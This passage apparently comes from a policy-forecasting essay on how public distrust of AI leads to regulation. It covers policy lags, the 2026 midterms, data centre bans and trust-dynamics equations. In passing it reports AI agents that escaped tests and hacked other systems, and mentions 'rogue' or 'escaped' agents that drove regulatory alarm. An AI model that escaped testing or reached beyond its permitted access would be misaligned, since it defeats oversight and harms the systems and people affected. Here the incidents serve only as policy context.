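where *D* is the demand for more policy, *W* is the amount people want and *P* is the amount they have. When the government does more, demand should fall even if nobody's ideal has changed. US defence spending fits the model well. More than half of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence in 1980, but only about 30% did two years later, after rapid increases. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found that governments in the United States, Britain and Canada also respond to this demand, most clearly on issues that voters care about.

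On this theory, a new AI law should reduce demand for the next one, and a weak law might reduce it nearly as much as a strong one if voters can't tell them apart. But the thermostat works only if people know what the government has done, and most Americans had heard little or nothing about President Trump's AI summit and executive order. Support for more regulation rose even as California's AI law took effect and the federal government began restricting models. Either people didn't notice these changes, or AI advanced so quickly that *W* rose faster than *P*.

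In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He tracked testimony in Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use it. A community of scientists and engineers brought proposals to hearings on earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over oil pollution law.

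The AI hacks of summer 2026 pushed AI up the congressional agenda, as a focusing event should. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited rogue agents and expert warnings as reasons to legislate. Two days later, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Yet Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

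Public attention may also fade. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, believes it can be solved, learns what the solution would cost and loses interest. Downs expected this mainly when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves. He also noticed that agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually outlast it. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea in 1985 against records of reorganisations in the US federal government, and found waves of activity broadly like those Downs described.

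The salience of immigration had a half-life of about a month in early 2026, so a bill that takes a year to pass needs more than one burst of attention. A takeoff might provide repeated bursts if it produced a new incident every few weeks. If AI were also taking jobs from a large part of the population, Downs's condition for the public losing interest would no longer hold.

### Whose preferences count

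The most pessimistic evidence comes from a 2014 paper by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people favoured, and 45% of those that four-fifths favoured.

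Critics have weakened this conclusion considerably. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method could miss real influence by ordinary people, because their views correlate so closely with those of the affluent. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reported in 2017 that majorities of middle-income and affluent people disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the middle-income majority got its way on 47% of those. Because the two groups usually agree, ordinary people often get the policies they want, regardless of whose influence produces them.

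For AI, Gilens and Page's more useful finding is that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only 43% of the time. If the hazard is constant, a rule that hasn't yet been adopted has about a 1.2% chance of being adopted in any given month. That gives a 10% chance of a rule during a nine-month takeoff and a 25% chance during a two-year one. Support for AI safety standards has been about 80% in some polls, so 1.2% is a reasonable starting value for a month without unusual events. It may be too high for obscure proposals, because pollsters tend to ask about ideas that politicians are already discussing.

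Organised opposition should lower the chance that distrust leads to regulation, and the AI industry has plenty of money to fund it. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

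### How long rules take

| Trigger | Response | Lag | What was ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US press reports on thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | Kennedy signs new drug law, 10 October 1962 | 3 months | A Senate bill from 1961 |
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Final rule on emergency planning, 19 August 1980 | 17 months | A regulator with powers |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | 17 months | Bills stalled for years |
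| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | German parliament votes to leave nuclear power, 30 June 2011 | Under 4 months | An earlier plan to leave |
| Cambridge Analytica revelations about Facebook data, 17 March 2018 | California privacy law, 28 June 2018 | Over 3 months | A citizens' ballot measure |
| Sandy Hook, 14 December 2012 | Federal gun law, 25 June 2022 | 9½ years | A bill with majority support |
| Veto of California's first frontier AI bill, 29 September 2024 | Its successor takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 15 months | The vetoed bill |
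| New York legislature passes its AI safety bill, June 2025 | It takes effect, 1 January 2027 | Over 18 months | The bill itself |

The laws that passed most quickly after an event came from bills that were already under way. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mostly over prices, and his bill was struggling when the *Washington Post* reported that an official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The law passed within three months, although the drug had never been on general sale in the United States. Measured from November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide, the lag is more than ten months, so a forecaster has to specify which event the public was reacting to.

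Germany decided quickly to abandon nuclear power for a similar reason. A previous centre-left government had legislated to close the reactors. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended their lives only months before Fukushima, but she ordered the oldest ones offline within four days of the accident. The last reactor didn't close until April 2023, so a quick decision can still take 12 years to carry out. California's privacy law took only three months to pass but didn't take effect until January 2020.

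No single accident prompted the AI laws, and they became weaker before they were enacted. After California's SB 1047 was vetoed, its author, state senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, which dropped developers' liability and focused on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act would originally have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul pushed to make it more like California's law, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

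Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, but the law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the audits don't start until 2028. Three months before the governor signed the law, OpenAI was supporting a different Illinois bill that would have shielded the company from liability for large-scale harms, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*.

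A law that is in force may still not constrain anyone if the state doesn't enforce it. In July 2026, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* noted that SB 53's transparency requirement was enforceable and that xAI's Grok 4.5 looked like the kind of model the law covered, but nobody knew whether the state would enforce the requirement.

Averaging only famous successes also makes the lag look too short. The mean lag for thalidomide, Three Mile Island, *Exxon Valdez*, Fukushima and Cambridge Analytica is about nine months. Adding Sandy Hook raises it to 26 months. Many other shocks have never produced a rule, and Congress held hearings on Cambridge Analytica but passed no general privacy law. Unless a forecaster also counts the months that passed without a rule in those cases, the estimated hazard will be too high.

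### Executive action

Presidents and agencies can act much faster than legislatures. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. Lawfare calls the arrangement that has developed since then a licensing system in practice.

Security concerns explain this step better than public opinion does. Americans had disliked AI for months while the White House worked against state regulation of it. Its national framework of March 2026 concentrated on overriding state rules, according to McGuire, and Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that an earlier order against state AI laws defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something*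 (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable change in the administration's attitude from that announcement. The government acted about two months later, in a month when fewer than 0.5% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem.

The use of export controls, a national security power, also suggests that capability drove the decision more than distrust did. Public hostility may still have made the decision politically safer, since few voters would punish a president for restraining an unpopular industry. But in a model, the main arrow for June should run directly from capability to policy, not through trust.

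The next round of executive action is harder to attribute. After September's alarm about escaped agents, Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the following week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force is to carry out an accord between the White House and six developers, and Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that it may let the industry set up its own safety standards body. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the force told companies to report incidents. It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

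Four months passed between the alarm and the auditors. Officials had good security reasons to act, but an election was also weeks away, and AI was becoming a higher priority for voters. The form of the response may also reflect its audience, since an accord with the companies lets a president show concern without imposing the slowdown he opposed.

### What the midterms tested

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the largest test so far of whether distrust of AI affects how people vote. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, described by Mills, AI came last among the factors in people's votes, at 1%. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also concludes that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, and Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call this an uncontroversial early verdict. Yet when Cygnal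 asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) interprets the results differently. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. But Republicans tend to favour data centres, averaging 3.64 out of 5 on Newsweek's scale. Newsweek doesn't give the share of House Republicans who were boosters, but if it were 80%, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters by chance. Its Senate figures are also inconsistent, since it describes two of five defeated Republicans as 60%.

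Data centres may have influenced the results in some places. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second district. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had hard-line positions on data centres. However, an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) found that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. When a party does well and uses the same message nearly everywhere, its wins are weak evidence that the message worked. Comparing the swing near proposed data centres with the swing in similar places without them would be more informative.

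Neither party had an established advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September poll that gave Republicans a small lead on handling it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

Even so, the election changed the odds of an AI law by changing who can block one. A scenario should include control of Congress as a separate input, because a war or a rise in prices can put a different party in charge of AI policy while trust in AI stays the same. Politicians can also respond before anyone votes. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

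### Congress and Brussels

In 2026, proposals for federal AI legislation drew attention but lacked the votes to pass. On 4 June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* predicted that both parties would resist it, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the election and Republican leaders reportedly had doubts.

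The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress. The bill still gave federal rules precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the industry trade group NetChoice warns that compulsory audits could put trade secrets at risk.

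By 4 December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

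This partly supports McGuire's prediction that delay changes the content of regulation as well as its timing. Six months of incidents, warnings and campaigning produced tougher bills but no law. These bills also had fewer Republican backers. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new FRONTIER Act, and SAFE had only one Republican backer.

Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027. By his election-night figures, Democrats might have 56 senators and need four Republicans to reach 60. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives to override him. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the midterm defeat could make him reconsider and the companies are softening their opposition. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, argues that the best moment for AI legislation comes right after the midterms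 and ends when the next primaries begin, so the hazard rate for passing a bill should be higher in early 2027 than a year later.

Even after a law passes, there can be a further delay before it takes effect. SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If it passed in March 2027, that would be September 2028, two years after the alarm that helped produce them. A model should use separate lags for the emergency powers and the later measures.

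The European Union already had a law, the AI Act. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, over agents that escaped tests and hacked other systems. That would be about five months after the first disclosure. The Commission could move this quickly because its powers over general-purpose models had taken effect in August, more than five years after it proposed the Act. The investigations may not lead to penalties, because some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web.

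### Blocked data centres

Distrust takes effect most directly through local opposition, because a company usually needs permission to build. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that communities blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. Voters then began to act directly. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a requirement for public approval of large tax-funded development districts, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). On 4 March, the council of Monterey Park, California, put a permanent data centre ban on the ballot, and voters passed it in June, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

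On 3 November the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the 27 measures that passed. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force, and measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the tally overstates national support for limits. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas, and few national AI policies have such similar support in both.

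These votes don't measure distrust in AI alone, because people also object to electricity bills, water use and buildings where, as focus group participants complained, "nobody actually works". *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) suggests that trust does matter. It describes a survey in which 71% of Americans didn't trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's interest. Companies may find it hard to win consent with promises. Microsoft offered in January 2026 to subsidise utility rates and limit water use near its sites, but The New Republic points out that nobody independent checks whether it keeps its word.

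The effect of data centre moratoriums on takeoff depends on timing. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned after the election that short moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. Suppose capacity would otherwise double in a year, the moratoriums last all year, and companies move half of the affected projects elsewhere. Capacity then grows by 78% instead of 100%, which sets the companies back about two months. If they can't move any, the delay is over four months. In a nine-month takeoff the effect would be close to zero, because the computers that matter would already be running.

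### Lawsuits, boycotts, staff and violence

A lawsuit can go ahead without majority support. Families have sued AI companies over several deaths, including those of teenagers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. Distrust can help such cases because many attorneys general are elected and jurors are members of the public. Courts can issue an order within days to stop a company from doing something, but big settlements take years. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and the national settlement came in 1998. Lawsuits also make internal documents public, which can cause a new trust shock long before a verdict.

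Boycotts look like a weaker response to distrust. Brayden King's research on boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 suggests that boycotts work mainly through bad publicity, not lost sales. More than a third of Americans who dislike AI use it anyway, and business customers with contracts can't leave as easily as someone who can just delete an app.

Employees have had more leverage. In April 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and by 1 June the company had decided not to renew it. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and the board did so within days. Staff can push in either direction, and they may care more about their company's success than the public does. Their power comes from being hard to replace, so it should shrink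 during a takeoff as AI does more of the research. A modeller who includes staff resistance in the last months of a scenario needs to explain why management still depends on those people.

Some opponents have turned to violence. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Three days later police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Violence could frighten officials away from approving projects, but it could also discredit peaceful opponents. In a 2020 study of the American civil rights era, Omar Wasow found that nonviolent protests moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans. It is safest to assume that attacks slightly reduce the pressure for regulation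 and make companies more secretive.

### China

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so public opinion can't shape law through votes. Their fear of unrest and collective action partly replaces that link. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third replied. Officials were considerably more likely to respond when the writer mentioned organising other people or complaining to higher authorities.

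When China's leadership wants to act, few others can block it. After a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in July 2011 and caused an outcry online, the government suspended approvals of new railways within three weeks. It dropped most of its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, less than two weeks after protests spread across several cities, although the controls were also failing and damaging the economy. China's rules on generative AI took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT came out. The government's desire to control information probably explains those rules better than public distrust does.

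For China, a forecaster should therefore use a short lag and a high threshold. Discontent may have no visible effect for years and then change policy within weeks. The state can also remove posts to hide an issue's salience from the public while monitoring that salience closely itself, so published opinion is an even worse guide there than in the United States. In an arms race scenario, the leadership might respond to anger over jobs with subsidies and censorship, without restricting its AI laboratories.

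### An estimate for the model

| Response | Lag: short, central, long | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order by a president or minister | 4 days, 2 months, 6 months | Germany in 2011; the Commerce Department in 2026 |
| Action by a regulator with existing powers | Days, 5 months, 17 months | Three Mile Island; the planned EU investigations |
| Local limit on new data centres | 3, 6, 12 months | Monterey Park; the rest is a guess |
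| State or national law with a bill ready, until it binds | 3 months, 15 months, never | The dated cases above |
| National law with no bill ready | 2 years, 4 years, never | Guess |
| Lawsuit that changes a product | Weeks, 3 years, 5 years or more | Guess, from tobacco |

A model needs a separate estimate of how much public opinion explains each response. As a guess, it might explain 10% of an emergency order like June's, 30% of something like the Super Intelligence Force and 80% of a local ballot measure. The model should attribute the rest to the event's direct effect on policy.

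If people can see AI's effects three months into a nine-month takeoff, a response has to come less than six months later to matter. Under the central lag estimates, only an executive order or a regulator using existing powers would be fast enough, and public opinion explains little about whether an executive order is issued. In a two-year takeoff the limit is 21 months, which is long enough to pass a law if someone drafted the bill beforehand.

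## Writing the feedback as equations

Events in a takeoff overlap, so a forecaster has to combine the estimates for shocks, half-lives and policy lags. For example, an accident might happen while trust is recovering from a leak and Congress is halfway through a bill. With equations, the forecaster can track the overlap and apply the same rule in every month of the scenario.

Forecasters already use equations for the technical side of takeoff. Tom Davidson's model, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), quantifies the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Trust has received less attention. According to *Trust or Check?* (2026), formal models of AI governance typically treat a user's trust as a one-off decision to adopt a product. That paper instead models repeated interactions, in which users decide how often to check an AI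 system while companies adapt to get as much value from users as possible. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effects of trust and public scandals on AI races among its questions for future research.

### One equation for trust

Let *T* be the percentage of people who trust an institution, *U* its usual level, and *x* the points of trust that new shocks remove in a given month. Then

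*T*ₜ₊₁ = *T*ₜ + *r*(*U* − *T*ₜ) − *x*ₜ,

where *r* is the fraction of the gap between actual and usual trust that closes each month. If no new shock arrives, the gap shrinks to (1 − *r*) of its size every month. After *h* months it is (1 − *r*)^*h* of its original size, and setting that to one half gives the half-life:

*h* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.1, the half-life is 6.6 months. Suppose 40% of people trust a company and an accident lowers that to 25%. Trust then recovers to 29% after three months, 32% after six, 36% after a year and 39% after two years.

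A forecaster who already has a half-life *h* can rearrange the formula to get *r* = 1 − 2^(−1/*h*). The central estimate for a hack with no visible victims is a half-life of two months, which gives an *r* of 0.29. The central estimates give 0.074 for a fatal accident and 0.007 for a national disaster. No single *r* fits all three, so it is better to keep a separate gap for each kind of shock, let each close at its own rate, and subtract the total from *U*. If people never forgive part of a loss, the forecaster lowers *U* by that part.

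Steady losses, such as those from continuing layoffs, push trust further below its usual level until the monthly recovery matches the monthly loss. If trust loses *x* points every month, the gap stops growing when it reaches *x*/*r*. With *r* at 0.1, a loss of one point a month eventually holds trust ten points below its usual level. With the two-year half-life suggested for job losses, the same monthly loss would eventually lead to a gap of 35 points, half of which would appear in the first two years. For losses this large, the forecaster should express each shock as a share of the people who still trust the institution.

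### Adding salience and the chance of a rule

Salience can follow an equation of the same form, with shocks that raise it:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + *q*(*M*₀ − *M*ₜ) + *y*ₜ.

Here *M* is the percentage of people who call AI a priority, *M*₀ is its usual level, *q* is the fraction of the gap between them that closes each month, and *y* is the number of points that new events add. Immigration's salience had a half-life of about a month in early 2026, which makes *q* 0.5. At that rate, if a monthly AI incident adds three points each time, salience peaks at six points above its usual level, because it fades so fast that the incidents hardly accumulate.

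Trust and salience then affect the hazard *p*, the chance that a binding rule arrives this month if it hasn't arrived yet:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ × 2^((*M*ₜ − *M*₀)/*m*) × 2^((*U* − *T*ₜ)/*d*) × *e*ₜ.

In a quiet month the hazard is *p*₀, and Gilens and Page's data on American policy suggest about 1.2%. The hazard doubles whenever salience rises by *m* points or trust falls by *d* points. The last term, *e*, is the event's direct effect on officials, and it equals 1 when there is none. The chance of a rule within *n* months is

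1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

My guess is that *m* is 10 points and *d* is 20. Suppose one accident lowers trust in a company by 15 points and raises salience by 10, the top of the range for an incident like the hacks of summer 2026. If *e* stays at 1 and *r* is 0.1, the chance of a rule within nine months rises from 10% to 17%. If further events held trust and salience at those levels for the whole nine months, the chance would be 31%. At least when salience fades this quickly, sustained public concern affects the chance of a rule more than the initial outrage does.

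So far, events change opinion and opinion changes the odds of a rule, but the rule affects neither events nor opinion, so the equations contain no feedback. To add it, the forecaster has to specify what the rule does once it takes effect. It might cut the monthly chance of an accident by a third, or slow the release of new models and so delay job losses. It should also reduce demand for the next rule, as in Wlezien's thermostatic model.

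### Controversies that cause more controversies

In the equations above, shocks come from outside the model, but one controversy can set off another. After the Hugging Face hack, other AI companies disclosed similar incidents, and each disclosure gave journalists a reason to write about the earlier ones again.

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, therefore treat controversy as a variable of its own. Their model concerns trust in AI systems that governments use for public decisions, such as allocating health care, so applying it to AI companies stretches it somewhat. The trust equation is

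*T*ₜ₊₁ = *AWT*ₜ + (*I* − *A*)*T*₁ + *BS*ₜ.

*T* is now a list with one number for each person, on a scale from 0 to 2. *W* is a table of who listens to whom, in which each person's weights add up to 1. *A* holds each person's susceptibility to other people, and *I* − *A* holds the weight they keep on their initial view, *T*₁. *S* is how much controversy each person perceives, and *B* holds their reactions to it, which are negative because controversy erodes trust. At each step, a person's trust is a blend of their contacts' trust and their initial view, reduced by their reaction to the latest controversy. The initial view pulls trust back much as *U* does in the simple model.

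The amount of controversy depends on a memory, *H*:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *γH*ₜ + *αT*ₜ + *βS*ₜ,

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* + *H*ₜ₊₁.

The constant *μ* is the controversy that arises regardless of the other terms. The coefficient *γ* is the fraction of memory that survives each step, *β* is how strongly present controversy increases future controversy, and *α* is the effect of trust on controversy. Lai and colleagues adapted this from the Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the rate of later ones, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. They simulate only the average path, not individual events.

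Since *S* equals *μ* plus *H*, substituting it into the memory equation gives

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *αT*ₜ + (*γ* + *β*)*H*ₜ + *βμ*.

Memory and self-excitation therefore affect recovery only through their sum. Trust can recover in the same way whether the public forgets scandals slowly, or forgets them quickly but each scandal exposes another.

To find out whether trust recovers from a disturbance, Lai and colleagues combine the deviations in trust and memory into one list. Each step multiplies that list by a fixed matrix, *J*, with *AW* and *B* in its top row and *αI* and (*γ* + *β*)*I* in its bottom row. The eigenvalues of *J* are the factors by which particular patterns of deviation grow or shrink at each step, and the spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue. Every deviation eventually dies away if the spectral radius is below 1, but almost any deviation, however small, grows if it is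 above 1.

### A worked case

The calculation is short when everyone reacts to controversy equally strongly, because each pattern then has its own quadratic equation. Let *n* be the network term, which measures how well a deviation in trust survives as people influence one another. Let *c* be *γ* + *β*, and let *b* be the common reaction to controversy. The eigenvalues are

*λ* = [*n* + *c* ± √((*n* − *c*)² + 4*αb*)] / 2.

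With *n* = 0.6, *c* = 0.9, *α* = 0.05 and *b* = −0.03, the square root is √(0.09 − 0.006), or 0.290, so the two values are 0.605 and 0.895. Both are below 1, so trust recovers. The paper's recovery time, −1/ln *λ*, is about 9 steps. A deviation shrinks to 37% of its original size in that time, and its half-life is 6.2 steps. The model has no fixed unit of time, so a step could be a week or a month.

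If *c* rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and nothing else changes, the larger value becomes 1.10, and a deviation doubles about every seven and a half steps. Just below the boundary, the system can still recover, but very slowly. At 0.99, recovery takes about 100 steps, so in a takeoff that lasts months, a forecaster might not be able to tell a barely stable system from an unstable one.

Lai and colleagues found the same boundary in simulations. With *γ* at 0.5, trust recovered only when *β* was below about 0.50. With *β* at 0.3, it recovered only when *γ* was below about 0.70. In both cases, *β* + *γ* was close to 1 at the boundary.

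They also compared three social networks of ten simulated people: a random one, an echo chamber with two groups that barely listened to each other, and a star in which everyone paid most attention to one person. After a burst of controversy, trust returned to its previous course in all three. The echo chamber left the two groups about ten times further apart than the random network did, but hardly changed the speed of recovery. That result holds when *γ* + *β* is well above people's susceptibility to one another. Otherwise, the shape of the network can determine whether trust recovers at all.

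### Fragile high trust and stable low trust

The initial level of trust, *T*₁, affects where trust settles but not whether it returns there after a disturbance, because *T*₁ doesn't appear in *J*. Suppose two countries share the values in the first worked case, with *γ* at 0.5, *β* at 0.4 and *μ* at 0.1, and everyone within each country is alike. Trust starts at 1.6 in one country and settles at about 1.51, while in the other it starts at 0.4 and settles at about 0.35. Both countries recover from a shock at the same rate. If the sum of memory and self-excitation rose to 1.1 in the more trusting country, its high trust would not help it recover from a shock.

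So a forecaster shouldn't assume that Singapore, where trust is high, would recover from an AI scandal better than the United States would. Low trust can also be stable, so low American trust doesn't mean that a collapse is near. Lai and colleagues warn that stability doesn't make an institution fair or legitimate. Trust may recover because officials fixed the problem, or because the people they harmed gave up complaining.

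A single shock also can't move the system across the boundary between recovery and collapse, because that boundary depends on the coefficients, and a shock changes only trust and controversy. In reality, a large enough accident might change the coefficients too. After a disaster, news organisations might assign permanent reporters to AI, so that each later incident gets more coverage and people remember it for longer. The forecaster would then have to add that change to the scenario as a separate event, with a date and a reason.

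### How far to rely on the model

The main difficulty is the sign of *α*. Lai and colleagues assume that higher trust leads to more controversy, partly because people who expect machines to be nearly perfect react strongly when the machines fail. They describe this assumption as a modelling choice and don't claim to have found it in data. In the two-country example, it oddly leaves the trusting country with nearly twice as much controversy as the distrustful one.

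The assumption also makes trust a stabilising influence, because when controversy lowers trust, the lower trust reduces later controversy. This is why the larger eigenvalue in the worked case is 0.895, slightly below the 0.9 it would be if trust and controversy had no effect on each other. Someone modelling a takeoff might reasonably expect lower trust to increase controversy instead, because a distrustful public is quicker to see an accident as a scandal.

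Reversing the sign barely matters in the worked case, where the eigenvalue becomes 0.905, but it matters a great deal when trust and controversy affect each other strongly. With the sign reversed, deviations start to grow once *α* times *b* reaches 0.04. With the original sign, the product has to reach 0.46 in size, though trust starts to swing above and below its usual level well before that. At 0.4, a full swing would take about nine steps, and the swings would die down slowly. Lai and colleagues suggest comparing such cycles with the pattern of scandal and recovery in real trust data, which would be a good way to test whether the sign is right.

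The equations are also linear, so when the system is unstable, trust keeps falling without limit and eventually drops below the bottom of its scale. The simulations had only five or ten people, and nobody has fitted the coefficients to surveys or news coverage. The model has no government that passes rules, so a forecaster would need to add the hazard equation to it.

For most scenarios, the sum *γ* + *β* is the useful quantity, and a forecaster could estimate it from how quickly attention fades. If AI follows the pattern of immigration, about half of the attention to a controversy carries over from one month to the next, which puts the sum near 0.5 and well within the stable range. But AI's salience kept rising in the autumn of 2026, and two monthly changes are too few to tell whether the controversy was sustaining itself or outside events kept it going. It makes sense to run the scenario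 twice, with the sum at 0.5 and then at 0.9.

### When early chance decides the outcome

Ray (2026), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, describes a system in which early bad luck can have a permanent effect, whereas in a stable linear model the effect eventually wears off. A public agency that funds research faces scientists who think politics is influencing its decisions. Some refuse to review proposals, and others flood the agency with their own. The agency uses AI to do the missing reviews, and members of the public accept this, reject it or go to court. Scientists and members of the public both tend to copy others whose choices are working out better.

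The agency's legitimacy, *L*, runs from 0 to 1. With simplified symbols, its equation is

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *L*ₜ + *k*₁(1 − *L*ₜ)*a*(1 − *f*) − *k*₂*DG* − *k*₃*j* − *k*₄*ZG*.

The variable *a* is the share of the public that accepts AI review, *j* is the share that rejects it, and *f* is the share of scientists who refuse to review. *D* is the sum of refusals, rejections and lawsuits, *G* is how politicised the agency appears, and *Z* is any emergency pay it offers reviewers. The *k*s are positive constants. Emergency pay reduces legitimacy because the public may see it as a bribe. A similar equation covers the legitimacy of AI review.

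Acceptance raises legitimacy, and higher legitimacy makes acceptance more attractive to the next person. Rejection reinforces itself in the same way. Legitimacy therefore tends to end near 1 or 0. In 5,000 runs with widely varied settings, it finished below 0.1 in 70% and above 0.9 in 30%.

Ray then ran 100 simulations from an identical start, with 400 scientists and 400 members of the public. Legitimacy recovered in 38 runs and collapsed in 62. The runs differed only in who happened to copy whom. The agency didn't clear its backlog of proposals in any of them, so public acceptance had little to do with how well the agency performed.

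The outcome also depended on how many scientists refused to review at the start. In runs without randomness, legitimacy recovered fully if 7% refused and collapsed if 20% did. At 45%, refusal spread to every scientist. Repairing the agency's reputation faster brought the same outcome sooner. But when the public's acceptance rebuilt confidence in AI review about twice as fast, legitimacy recovered fully instead of collapsing. Ray suggests that public consultation and explanation might speed up this rebuilding.

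The 38% depends on how the simulation introduces chance and on baseline settings that Ray hasn't calibrated to data, so it is not an estimate for any real agency. A different, commonly used method of introducing chance produced five kinds of outcome instead of two. The baseline settings also lie close to the border between recovery and collapse, where luck matters most. The extreme endings are implausible as levels of trust, since even Japan's energy industry kept some public trust after Fukushima.

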